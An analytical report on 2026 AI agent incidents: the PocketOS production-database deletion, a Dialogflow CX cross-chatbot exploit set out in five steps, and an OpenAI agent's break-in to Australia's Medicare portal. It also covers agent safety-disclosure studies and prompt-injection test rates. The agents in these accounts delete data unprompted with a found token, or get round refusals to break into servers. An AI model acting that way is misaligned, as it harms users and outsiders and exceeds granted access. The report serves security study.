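An agent can do serious damage even when nobody has misled it, if it makes a poor decision and has far more access than its task requires. In April 2026, a coding agent trying to fix a login problem deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car-rental firms.

Excess permission is access that a task doesn't need. People usually grant it because one broad key is quicker to set up than several narrow ones. It can go unnoticed for years while only ordinary programs use the key.

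Shared credentials are keys or accounts that several people or programs use. Because all of them act under the same identity, the server can't apply different limits to each. The security firm Tenable (2025) found an example in Dialogflow CX, Google's platform for building customer-service chatbots. Anyone allowed to edit a chatbot's tools could make them call other Google Cloud services using the token of an account that belonged to the platform, even if that person had no permission to use those services. Google has since fixed this.

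Programmers normally test changes in a staging environment, a copy of the system that customers don't use, before applying them to production, the live system. The separation fails if a key available in staging also works in production.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion on X the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Mahmoud Abdelwahab replied for Railway, the company that hosted the database, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. They agree on the main events but describe Railway's tokens and backups differently.

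On Friday 24 April, the agent built into the code editor Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment. It came across login details that didn't match and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, Railway's term for a virtual disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed a token to do so, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.

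The agent then sent a single request to Railway's API, which programs use to manage a Railway account. The token was valid, so Railway's server immediately deleted the volume, which held the live database. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

The deletion also erased the volume's backups, as Railway's documentation said it would, and the newest copy Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, the rental firms had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover any newer data.

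Railway eventually recovered all the data, according to Abdelwahab, and Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* reports that Crane confirmed this. Abdelwahab explains that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard. Railway also keeps disaster copies at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups. On the Saturday, however, neither Crane nor, apparently, the Railway staff he was dealing with knew that the data could be saved.

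### The model's error and the infrastructure's

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether other environments used the same volume. Crane calls this a confession. Futurism cautions that his account relies heavily on the agent's own explanation. A model writes such an explanation after the event, and it may not match what caused the decision. The case against the agent doesn't depend on that explanation, because Railway and Crane agree that nobody requested a deletion and that the agent used a token it had found on the developer's machine.

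The agent also said it had broken its standing instructions. The rule it quoted forbids destructive git commands, such as overwriting a project's shared history. (Most developers use git to track versions of their code.) A request to Railway is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, didn't cover it. The short approval lists in browser agents have the same weakness. Crane concludes that prompt instructions can only advise a model, and that the API and the token system have to enforce the limits.

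He also blames Cursor, whose documentation advertises guardrails that can stop commands from destroying live systems. His post doesn't say whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands. That setting matters because a developer asked to approve deleting a disk during a login fix would have had a good chance of stopping it.

Railway's part was larger. The token gave access to everything in Crane's account, and he says Railway never warned him of this on its setup page. He claims that Railway's tokens cannot be restricted. Abdelwahab says they can be limited to a single workspace, project or environment, but admits that the setup process didn't make this choice obvious and that the easiest route produced the broadest token.

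A token limited to staging would have prevented the deletion. However, the narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit where they can be used, not which actions they allow. If Crane needed his token to manage his live service's domains, even a carefully chosen one might have been able to delete the live database. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for OAuth, the system through which outside applications connect to a user's account.

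Railway's dashboard gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion, but deletions through the API took effect immediately. Abdelwahab says the API handled the agent's request like one from an ordinary deployment script. Any program with the token and the wrong volume number could have caused the same loss, but an ordinary script would not have gone looking for a token when it ran into a problem, as the agent did.

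Railway (2026) announced on 1 May that customers could now also undo deletions made through the API, for up to 48 hours. It also delayed the deletion of backups and promised to review how customers choose tokens. The undo period is a good remedy for this accident, since it works whether a person, a script or an agent makes the mistake. It doesn't protect data that an agent erases inside a database without deleting the volume.

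Abdelwahab recommends that agents use Railway's tool server, which issues short-lived tokens and lets the user pick the projects an agent can reach. He overstates the protection when he says the server's fixed set of tools makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue. The tools limit what an agent can do through that server, but the PocketOS agent bypassed Railway's safer routes by using a token it had found on disk. A customer who installs the tool server but leaves such a token in a file still faces that risk.

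A similar accident in July ended worse. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, reports that Claude Opus 5 mistook a developer's live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. Opus 5 is newer than the model PocketOS used, so developers can't count on better models to prevent such accidents when test and live systems aren't kept separate.

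### Google's chatbot platform: one edit permission, many chatbots

The security firm Varonis found a more serious access flaw in Dialogflow CX, the platform in Tenable's example, and made it public on 7 July 2026. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) explains how somebody with permission to edit one chatbot could take control of others in the same Google Cloud project, the unit in which a customer groups its cloud services. Despite the name, no chatbot acted on its own initiative, and the attack didn't involve deceiving a model.

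Developers can add short Python programs, called Code Blocks, to a chatbot's conversation flow, for example to check what a customer has typed. Google runs this code on its own servers. All the chatbots in a project that used Code Blocks shared one running environment, and the code in it could change the environment's own files. The attack worked as follows:

1. The attacker adds a Code Block to the one chatbot they are allowed to edit.
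2. The Code Block downloads a modified copy of the file that runs everybody's Code Blocks and overwrites the original.
3. From then on, the attacker's file runs whenever any chatbot in the project executes a Code Block. It can read the conversation so far and send it to an outside server.
4. It can also make a chatbot display a message of the attacker's choosing, such as a request to enter a password again.
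5. The attacker restores the original Code Block, so the customer sees nothing unusual in the editing console.

Google Cloud's documentation page *Access control* explains how to give an account access to one chatbot in a project but not the others. This restriction applied to requests to Google's API, but not to what a program could do once it was running in the shared environment. Suppose an insurer had one chatbot for questions about opening hours and another for claims, both with Code Blocks. A contractor with permission to edit only the first could have read customers' conversations about their claims.

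The permission was in effect a right to run code, as The Hacker News (2026) points out, but an administrator could reasonably take its name, "dialogflow.playbooks.update", to mean a right to edit content. A playbook is the set of instructions that structures a chatbot's conversation.

Varonis found two related weaknesses. The shared environment had unrestricted internet access, so the attacker's code could send data out even if the customer had set up Google's perimeter controls to prevent this. The code could also obtain a token for a Google-managed account, but that account had few privileges, so the immediate danger was small.

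The attack required a permission that a stranger on the internet wouldn't have. The Hacker News describes the realistic attacker as a malicious insider or someone who has taken over a developer's account. A coding agent logged in with a developer's account might have the same permission, though Varonis didn't demonstrate this.

### Google's response

Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished the repair in June. Seven months is a long time to fix a flaw that exposed customers' conversations. Neither company knows of any attack that used it but, as with EchoLeak, that is only weak evidence that there were none. Google's logs didn't record the change to the file, so customers would have had trouble noticing an attack.

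A Google Cloud spokesperson told Axios that the company had fully mitigated the problem and that "no customer action is required" (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*, 2026). But Varonis writes that it and Google both recommend that customers check their chatbots for suspicious edits. Both statements can be true if Google meant only that customers have nothing to install. Customers who want to know whether someone attacked them before June still have to search the records of past edits, and they would not learn this from Google's statement alone.

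Google assigned the flaw no CVE number, although other Dialogflow CX flaws that it repaired on its own servers do have them. *CVE-2025-12952* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, describes one that let a chatbot developer gain rights over a whole project. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-48647 · Google Cloud · Dialogflow Cx* (2026) describes another, with a severity score of 9.4, that could let a user with limited roles take over a project by importing a playbook. Both records state that customers don't need to do anything. Server-side repair therefore can't explain the omission, which looks inconsistent and leaves a gap in the public history of a product that has had several access flaws.

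### The Medicare portal

Unlike the PocketOS agent, which had a working token, the OpenAI agent that broke into an Australian government website in June 2026 had no account there. It had only internet access and a research question about medical spending to answer.

The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). It then targeted Services Australia's statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI later told Services Australia that the model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions sent through the portal's public interface without a password. The agent read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file.

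OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patients' records or deleted anything. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese also said there was no evidence of access to individual Medicare details. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* names three other public bodies that the agent may have affected, including the institute it tried first, but this was unconfirmed.

This happened during internal testing, not ordinary customer use. TechRadar describes the task as part of an internal capability evaluation. Information Age calls the agent an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* calls it a research model. OpenAI is less specific in its own statement, in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), saying that the models "attempted to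 look up answers" and took unintended actions. OpenAI discovered the breach in a review of both evaluation and training runs, so it may have happened in training, but the evidence favours an evaluation.

The agent therefore did have too much access, though not to Medicare's files. OpenAI's test let an agent without the usual safeguards send requests to live government websites. A test that needs public statistics could instead use saved copies of the pages, or a connection that lets the agent fetch only approved addresses. Either would make the test less realistic, but a failure would be much less likely to affect someone else's server.

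| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in the US) | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff read the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the vulnerability and tell the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency |
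| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach |
| 23 November | The minister for government services, Katy Gallagher, releases almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, tabled in parliament at a senator's request |

TechRadar dates OpenAI's discovery to 11 August and counts 84 days between the breach and the email. On those dates, OpenAI took 54 days to notice the breach and another 30 to report it. OpenAI says it searched through billions of runs, which may explain the 54 days but also means that nobody was watching closely enough to stop the agent at the time. The 30 days are harder to justify, because the server remained open to anyone else who found the same flaw. Albanese criticised OpenAI for the delay and said investigators would also look at why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

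On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) published advice on AI agents. It told people not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, and warned organisations with online services that agents might quickly find and exploit vulnerabilities. If TechRadar's date is right, OpenAI discovered a real example on an Australian government server that same day. The directorate didn't hear about it for another five weeks.

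### Security flaw, behavioural failure or both?

A system has a security flaw if a person or a simple script could have caused the same harm by sending the same requests. A behavioural failure is something the model did that its user hadn't asked for or had ruled out, and a single event can involve both.

The Google flaw was purely a security flaw, because the attack didn't depend on a model's behaviour. The PocketOS deletion involved both a security flaw and a fault in the agent's behaviour. Railway's API would have deleted the volume for any program with that token, and the agent took a destructive step that nobody had requested. The Medicare breach also involved both, but the two faults belonged to different organisations. Services Australia ran a server that accepted commands from strangers, and OpenAI's agent kept looking for a way in after the websites had refused it access. OpenAI's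 test was also loosely contained, which was a separate security weakness.

| Event | Security flaw | Behavioural failure | Who dealt with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS deletion | Account-wide token, immediate deletion through the API | Unrequested deletion with a token the agent had found | PocketOS and Railway |
| Dialogflow CX flaw | Code from separate chatbots in one writable environment | None | Varonis and Google |
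| Medicare breach | A server that ran outsiders' commands, and a test with access to live websites | Getting round a refusal | OpenAI's security team, Services Australia, the Australian Signals Directorate and a government taskforce |

People who treat an incident like the PocketOS deletion as only bad behaviour by a model, or only a security flaw, tend to fix only part of the problem. If Railway had blamed only the model, it could have left its API unchanged and waited for Anthropic to train a more careful model. Treating the deletion purely as a security flaw would have given no one a reason to ask why an agent with a login problem went searching for credentials. Crane put off the question of the model's responsibility and wrote mainly about Cursor and Railway.

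In the Medicare case, the label also affected how quickly people reacted. TechRadar reports that OpenAI found the breach while investigating "misaligned model activity", a label that describes the model's behaviour. But OpenAI's email to Services Australia reported a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox where the public can report such flaws. Security staff opened it about 36 hours later, during a routine daily check. On 14 September, the agency's security chief was still telling colleagues about "a potential vulnerability".

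OpenAI's description was accurate, and the body of the email said that a model had read files on the server. But most messages to an inbox like that warn of a weakness somebody could exploit, and this one reported an intrusion that had already happened. A call to the Australian Signals Directorate would probably have got a faster response. Services Australia shares the blame, since its staff had the full text from 11 September.

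The label also affects where the public can read about an event. A CVE entry describes a flaw in a product, so a model's poor decision doesn't naturally fit in one. A system card can report how often a model takes destructive actions in tests, as OpenAI's cards do for workplace tasks, but it won't cover a hosting company's tokens. Companies may also have no duty to publish anything. Fortune (2026) reported in September that no US law required OpenAI to disclose incidents of this kind.

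Public databases of AI incidents cover some of what these documents leave out. The AI Incident Database lists the Medicare breach as incident 1707 and the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469. Its *PocketOS* page mentions both the broad token and the recovery of the data. The entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), is less reliable because its AI-generated summary reports "significant data loss" and doesn't mention that Railway got the data back.

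These databases mostly collect events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did. The Dialogflow CX flaw doesn't fit easily, because nobody is known to have exploited it and no model misbehaved. The flaw has no CVE entry either, so a customer who wants to know whether their chatbots were exposed before June 2026 has to come across Varonis's report or the press coverage.

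## The AI Agent Index: what developers of 30 agents publish about safety

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records what the developers of 30 AI agents had published about their products by 31 December 2025. It consists of a public database and a peer-reviewed paper, and is the main systematic evidence on how developers document agents. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 agents and found ample information about capabilities but little about safety. The second edition has different selection rules and mostly new or revised questions, so comparing the two doesn't show whether disclosure has improved.

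### How the researchers chose and described the agents

The AI Agent Index selected its 30 agents from 95 candidates, found mainly by querying AI research tools. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, make at least three tool calls on its own in pursuit of a broad goal, make changes with tools it selected, and handle loosely specified tasks. It also had to be publicly available, general-purpose, and usable without programming skills. It needed one sign of importance as well, such as heavy search traffic or a developer worth at least $1 billion.

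Twelve of the 30 agents are chat assistants with tools, including ChatGPT Agent and Claude Code. Five are browser agents, a category that also includes agents that operate a phone or desktop. The other 13 are enterprise platforms, such as Microsoft Copilot Studio, which companies use to build agents for their own work. These rules leave out several products from the cases above. The Index excludes GitHub's Copilot agent because it only writes code, and it concentrates on Microsoft's Copilot Studio rather than the ready-made Microsoft 365 Copilot that EchoLeak affected.

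The AI Agent Index has 45 fields for each agent, or 1,350 in total. Eight fields per agent concern safety, and the rest cover topics such as price, ownership, tools and user controls. Seven of its authors filled in the fields, each handling the same fields for every agent, and a second person reviewed each entry. They used only public material, such as documentation, websites, demos and policies, and ran no tests on the agents. They wrote "None found" when they could find no public information and "None" when they could confirm that something didn't exist.

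On 12 December 2025, the researchers sent the companies draft entries and asked for corrections by 11 January. Only 23 percent replied, and according to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, 4 of 30 made substantive comments. The deadline fell just after the holidays, so a company's silence doesn't mean it agreed with its entry.

### Where information is missing

The researchers found no information for 227 of the Index's 1,350 fields. Safety fields make up 18 percent of the Index (240 fields) but 59 percent of the empty fields (135). This is partly because some other fields, such as the developer's name, are always easy to fill. Still, more than half of the safety fields were empty. The share of safety fields left empty was 66 percent for enterprise platforms, 60 percent for browser agents and 44 percent for chat assistants.

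Even these figures overstate disclosure. Staufer and colleagues count the "None found" entries for each safety field and, for most fields, separately count the agents with something specific to report. The first column of figures below is 30 minus the number of "None found" entries.

| Safety field | Agents with any entry | Agents with specific information |
|---|---|---|
| Technical guardrails | 21 | No single count |
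| Sandboxing | 13 | 9 |
| Types of risk evaluated | 11 | No single count |
| Internal safety evaluations | 9 | 5 |
| Third-party testing | 8 | 3 |
| Capability benchmarks | 15 | 9 |
| Bug bounty or channel for reporting flaws | 22 | 18 |
| Known incidents | 8 | 8 |

An entry can contain only "unsure" or "not applicable", or mention a test without its results. This is probably why the numbers in the first column are usually higher. The most important row for a customer is internal safety evaluations, for which 25 of the 30 agents had no published results.

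Two of the eight fields are poor measures of safety disclosure. Benchmarks mostly measure what an agent can do, and an empty incident field may mean that nothing has gone wrong. Leaving out both makes little difference, because about 54 percent of the remaining fields are empty.

### Frontier companies and enterprise platforms

Staufer and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google "focus on existential and behavioral alignment risks" and publish system cards on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse. Developers of enterprise platforms define safety mainly in terms of compliance and data security. Of the 30 agents, 25 had a documented compliance standard, but buyers could rarely find test results for the agents themselves.

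The statement about frontier companies describes the emphasis of their documents, which can still cover operational security. The Index's entry for Claude Code cites a test in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card that used a Gray Swan benchmark to attack tool-using models. At least one frontier company was thus publishing such results in 2025, and system cards from 2026 contain more of them, as the next section describes.

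The AI Agent Index found the most thorough safety reporting at the frontier companies OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety fields, while Manus and Moonshot AI's agent each had information in only one. A buyer who avoided frontier companies because of their emphasis on catastrophic risk would usually get a product with less safety documentation.

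Almost all the agents in the Index use GPT, Claude or Gemini, except those from Chinese developers with their own models. A smaller company can point to the model's system card, but the tests in that card don't cover the tools, permissions and memory the company has added. Staufer and colleagues warn that documentation limited to the model may give buyers false assurance. EchoLeak and the forged click in Claude for Chrome support this warning, because both exploited flaws in the software around the model.

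### Comet: high autonomy and no published test results

The Index rates autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the agent, to level 5, where the user only watches. It puts Perplexity's browser Comet at levels 4 to 5. According to the Index's *Comet* entry, the user can stop the agent at any time but has little opportunity to guide it as it works. The annotators couldn't decide between the two levels because they never saw Comet ask for approval.

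The AI Agent Index found no internal safety results, outside testing, benchmarks or sandboxing for Perplexity's Comet. It did find information for the other four safety fields. Perplexity had described defences against prompt injection, identified prompt injection as a risk it evaluated, and set up a way to report flaws. The incident field lists Brave's findings and reports of a hidden interface that could run commands on the user's computer.

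The University of Cambridge's February 2026 announcement of the Index, *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, calls Comet one of the least transparent agents. The field count doesn't support that, because Comet's four of eight is slightly better than the average for browser agents. The better criticism is that Comet acted with very little supervision, often in a browser logged in to the user's accounts, while Perplexity had published no results showing how well its defences worked.

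### HubSpot Breeze: safety as the customer's job

HubSpot sells software for sales, marketing and customer service. With Breeze, its customers build agents by filling in templates instead of writing code. People make many decisions when creating an agent, but the finished agent can start by itself when a record changes and work without anyone watching, which the Index rates as level 5. HubSpot requires approval for actions by default, but customers can set up automatically triggered agents to run without it.

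Staufer and colleagues found that HubSpot used PurpleLlama, a set of protective tools from Meta, and had hired PacketLabs to run a penetration test. HubSpot published neither the test's method nor its results, though it did publish its compliance with standards such as SOC 2, an audit standard for how a company protects data. HubSpot's *Breeze Agents* page lists three frameworks under "Security Controls", two of them from OWASP, a non-profit body for software security. These frameworks help a company decide what to check, but customers can't learn from the list what HubSpot found.

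Breeze limits an agent through tool permissions and user roles, and leaves further safeguards to the customer. This is common among the 13 enterprise platforms, seven of which describe guardrails that customers can set up but do not describe any sandboxing. OpenAI's AgentKit, a product for building agents, also offers guardrails as optional modules, so even a frontier company may leave safeguards to customers when it sells a platform.

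Some of this is reasonable, because the customer can know which records its agent needs and HubSpot can't. But the customer can't inspect the model or easily find out how the agent responds to a hostile message. The paper calls this "safety delegation". The preprint of *The 2025 AI Agent Index* doesn't use that phrase and suggests that the split in knowledge can also lead to more robust solutions, but it gives no example from HubSpot.

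The researchers also describe Breeze's focus on internal databases as a natural sandbox that limits outside harm. This understates the risk, because those databases hold customer records that a thief would want. One of the Breeze agents answers support requests, so it routinely reads text from outsiders. HubSpot could test the standard version of that agent against hostile requests and publish the results without knowing how each customer has configured it.

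### How much a filled field can tell

Staufer and colleagues print Claude Code's whole entry as a sample. The record is complete, but four of its eight safety fields only refer to the Opus 4.5 system card, which describes a model rather than the agent. The fields for risks evaluated and internal safety results contain the same sentence, which says that the card has a section on agentic misuse.

This is hard to reconcile with the Index's rules, which require annotators to assess the agent and not to count tests of the underlying model unless the developer has put them in context. The Opus 4.5 tests may qualify, since some of them involve tools. If they don't, Claude Code drops from eight filled fields to four, the same number as Comet. Anthropic still published far more than Perplexity, so the number of filled fields is a poor guide to their contents.

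The guardrails field also lists some protections, such as blocking risky websites and asking before a purchase, that come from Anthropic's help page for a different product, Claude in Chrome. The incident field mentions only a spying campaign in which attackers used Claude Code. Guan had by then privately shown Anthropic how to steal keys through its GitHub action, but nobody could have learned that from public sources.

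### "None found" and "not done"

Perplexity commissioned the Trail of Bits audit of Comet before launch, and its security lead credits the review with helping the company close gaps in time. The Index lists "None found" for third-party testing of Comet. The public account of the audit appeared seven weeks after the Index's cutoff, on the same day as Cambridge's announcement, so the entry was correct by the Index's rules. Readers could still have wrongly taken it to mean that nobody outside Perplexity had tested Comet.

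Other companies may also have unpublished tests. The Index can't show how many, because it would record a company that tested carefully but published nothing the same way as one that never tested. The difference matters less to a customer comparing products, since neither company has published results to judge.

The researchers also say they may have missed documents in languages other than English and Mandarin. Only one in five of the Chinese companies in the index had a documented safety framework, but the researchers caution that these companies may comply with standards without saying so publicly.

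### Figures that don't agree

The conference paper and Cambridge's announcement give different totals, and neither explains why. Both have the same cutoff date, so new disclosures shouldn't be the cause. The researchers probably corrected or reclassified entries.

| | Cambridge announcement, February 2026 | Conference paper, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Empty fields, out of 1,350 | 198 | 227 |
| Agents with known incidents or security concerns | 5 | 8 |
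| Safety fields empty, browser agents | 64% | 60% |
| Safety fields empty, enterprise platforms | 63% | 66% |
| Safety fields empty, chat assistants | 43% | 44% |

Browser agents have the worst record in the announcement, while enterprise platforms have the worst in the paper. The ranking could easily change because of a single agent, since there are only five browser agents. The classification also isn't entirely consistent. The paper treats an agent called Browser Use as a browser agent when it discusses autonomy, but the AI Agent Index home page lists it under enterprise.

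Small numbers also weaken the paper's claim that security incidents "concentrate in browser agents". Only two of the eight agents with known incidents or concerns are browser agents. Browser agents are affected at a higher rate than the other groups, but one more or one fewer affected browser agent would change that rate considerably.

In its text, the AI Agent Index reports that 23 of the 30 agents had no information on third-party testing and that three had documented tests (Claude, ChatGPT and Codex). Claude Code is probably one of the remaining four, since its entry cites the Gray Swan test. HubSpot's agent may be another, since it had a penetration test that wasn't published. The chart of empty fields gives 22 instead of 23, perhaps because the annotators marked one agent "None" rather than "None found", though it could be a simple mistake. By either count, no more than eight agents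 had any entry on outside testing.

The number of agents with their own system cards is uncertain too. The paper's main count, which the Cambridge announcement repeats, is four: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. But according to the paper's case study of ChatGPT Agent, only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have dedicated cards. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use isn't on the list of 30 under that name, though it may be part of one of Google's three entries. Four of 30 is therefore probably the most favourable count, and a stricter count could be one or two.

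Both versions report that 25 of 30 agents had no published internal safety results, and correcting a few entries wouldn't change this main result much. The errors would matter if the argument depended on small differences between products or groups.

### Is it "safety washing"?

Staufer and colleagues argue that the pattern suggests "a weaker form of 'safety washing'", in which companies publish high-level frameworks but disclose the evidence selectively. "Safety washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", where a company exaggerates its care for the environment. The term usually implies that a company intends to give a better impression than the facts support.

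Developers refer to a safety framework for 15 of the 30 agents, but disclose internal safety results for only five. HubSpot's page is the clearest example of this gap between policies and results, because it presents general frameworks as security controls and gives no findings.

The charge also rests on the claim that developers reveal more about capabilities than about safety, but the gap in reported results is small. Developers reported benchmark results for nine agents and internal safety results for five. Companies describe their products' features at length, but most published few measurements of any kind. A company that publishes neither benchmark nor safety results may be secretive or careless, but it isn't using benchmark results to distract from missing safety results.

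The phrase "selectively disclosed" also implies that the companies have evidence to disclose. Cambridge's announcement goes further and says developers are "withholding evidence" of their safety practices. The Index can't establish that from public documents. Perplexity had an unpublished audit while Comet was on sale. This looks like selective disclosure, but Perplexity may have delayed publication for another reason, such as to allow time to fix the flaws.

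The charge of trying to look safer than it is fits Anthropic poorly on prompt injection. In 2025 Anthropic volunteered attack success rates for its browser agent, which companies with that aim don't usually do. Its silence about particular flaws, such as the one in its GitHub action, is a separate failing that the Index wasn't designed to detect.

Staufer and colleagues also call the reporting "inconsistent", which is a better word because it applies both to companies that test but don't report it and to those that never test. Readers can use it without knowing the companies' motives.

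## What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report about prompt injection

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published attack rates for prompt injection in the system cards of their main models, but the rates are hard to compare because they come from different tests that count different things. Anthropic reports attack success rates of 31.5 percent, 2.0 percent and 0 percent for its models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists 99.79 percent of attacks in one test and fails in 8.5 percent of cases in another.

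### What the percentages count

In the card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic describes a browser test with 129 web environments containing attacks that professional red-teamers (testers who play the attacker) helped develop. Each environment got ten attempts. Without safeguards, 31.5 percent of attempts succeeded. An attacker needs only one success, however, and at least one attempt succeeded in 62.8 percent of the environments. Safeguards reduced these figures to 0.5 percent of attempts and 3.9 percent of environments.

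The safeguards include probes, which are small detectors trained on the model's internal activity. These probes scan what the agent reads. A stronger setting called auto mode also screens the agent's actions.

Anthropic published results for the next Opus model, Claude Opus 5, in its *System Card* (2026) in July. The table below compares the two models using extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it acts. In the computer-use tests, the agent operates ordinary programs through their windows and buttons. Shade is an automated attacker built by Gray Swan.

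| Surface and model | Attacker | Tries per scenario | Successful attempts, safeguards off | Successful attempts, safeguards on | Scenarios broken, off | Scenarios broken, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser, Opus 4.8 | Red-teamers' attacks, developed against Opus 4.7 | 10 | 31.5% | 0.5% | 81 of 129 | 5 of 129 |
| Browser, Opus 5 | Red-teamers' attacks | 10 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
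| Coding, Opus 4.8 | Shade, trained on older models | 200 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 5 | Shade, trained on older models | 200 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | Shade | 200 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | Shade | 200 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

Opus 5 is much more robust than Opus 4.8 on all three surfaces. In computer use, Opus 4.8 was less robust than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, against which only 0.46 percent of attempts succeeded. Anthropic reports the figures for both models and says Opus 4.8 is less likely to mistake harmless content for an attack, which matters because a model that often makes that mistake abandons legitimate work.

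The safeguards made the biggest difference in the browser. In computer use, they had no measurable effect on how many scenarios the attacker broke against Opus 4.8 over 200 tries. The extra broken scenario in the table comes from a single successful attempt.

A model's resistance to prompt injection on one surface, such as coding, is weak evidence of its resistance on another. Without safeguards, prompt injections succeeded against Anthropic's Mythos 5 in 0.45 percent of coding attempts but 29.7 percent of browser attempts. Sonnet 5, a less capable model, did best in the browser, at 0.93 percent. A single average would have hidden Mythos 5's weakness in the browser. VentureBeat credits Anthropic with reporting results for each surface, which it says other developers don't do.

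The zero result for Opus 5, which made headlines including The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, applies only with auto mode on. Without safeguards, attacks succeeded in 11 of the 129 scenarios with thinking and 15 without it. Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, an agent product that uses probes even when auto mode is off. Anthropic left the setting with probes but no auto mode out of its comparison, so Cowork users who don't use auto mode have no figure for their setup.

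Finding no broken scenarios in 129 also does not rule out some failures. If the scenarios were a random sample of what an agent encounters, a true failure rate of 2.3 percent would still produce this result about one time in twenty. The sample was not random, however, because Anthropic chose environments with strong attacks that the agent was certain to see.

### How far the attackers adapted

Anthropic warns in its cards that fixed collections of known attacks can give "a false sense of security", and describes its tests on each surface as using adaptive attackers, though "adaptive" means different things in different tests. In the browser test, the red-teamers adapted their attacks to Opus 4.7. Anthropic then reused these attacks on Opus 4.8 and cautioned that they might miss weaknesses specific to the newer model. The Opus 5 card repeats exactly the same results for Opus 4.8 without safeguards,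 so Opus 5 probably faced the same attacks. If so, nobody in this test revised an attack after it failed against Opus 5 or auto mode.

In the coding test, Shade trained on the same 40 scenarios but against earlier models. That makes the test harder than one that uses a list of old attacks, but easier than one where the attacker studies the current model. The attacker in the Google DeepMind study of Gemini 4 Argon, which succeeded in 34 of 100 scenarios, was closer to the second kind. Attacks on Opus 5 without safeguards succeeded in a similar share of coding scenarios (13 of 40), but this doesn't show that the two models are equally robust, because the tasks, the attackers' goals and the number of tries all differed.

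Anthropic argues that its tests are in some ways harsher than real life, where a criminal usually doesn't know how the victim's agent works and risks detection with every attempt. This is a fair point about attacks sent to a single company's mailbox, but it applies less to text on a public web page, which may reach thousands of agents with no extra effort from the attacker.

Anthropic keeps replacing easy tests with stronger attackers, which is good practice but means that only results for models within the same card can be safely compared. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 reports that Shade succeeded on 0.3 percent of single coding attempts, while the figure for the later Opus 4.8 was 7.03 percent. In between, Shade had stopped finding successful attacks against the latest models, and Gray Swan trained a stronger version. The browser test also changed. In November 2025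 Anthropic reported an attack success rate of 8.0 percent for Opus 4.5 without safeguards and 1.4 percent with its improved ones. For Opus 4.8, the rate was near zero on the old browser test and 31.5 percent on the new one.

### Four tests from one security firm

Gray Swan's name appears on several results in the cards, and they measure different things:

- The Agent Red Teaming benchmark, or ART, is a fixed set of attacks on agents that use tools. In the Opus 4.8 card, attacks had a 9.6 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries. Anthropic has since retired it as too easy.
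- The Indirect Prompt Injection benchmark, or IPI, replaced it. It uses attacks from 28 newer scenarios in coding, computer use and tool use.
- In a one-week bug bounty, people attacked Opus 4.8 and other models directly for prizes, without knowing which model they faced.
- Shade is the automated attacker in the coding and computer-use tests.

Results from the IPI benchmark can differ even for the same model. Anthropic's card reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable version of OpenAI's previous model, has a 20.0 percent chance of at least one failure in 15 tries, while OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 27.0 percent.

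| Model | Attacks in the set | Published by | Safeguards | At least one success in 15 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1,130 | Anthropic | Off | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1,130 | Anthropic | Off | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | 1,130 | Anthropic | Whatever the public service includes | 16.5% |
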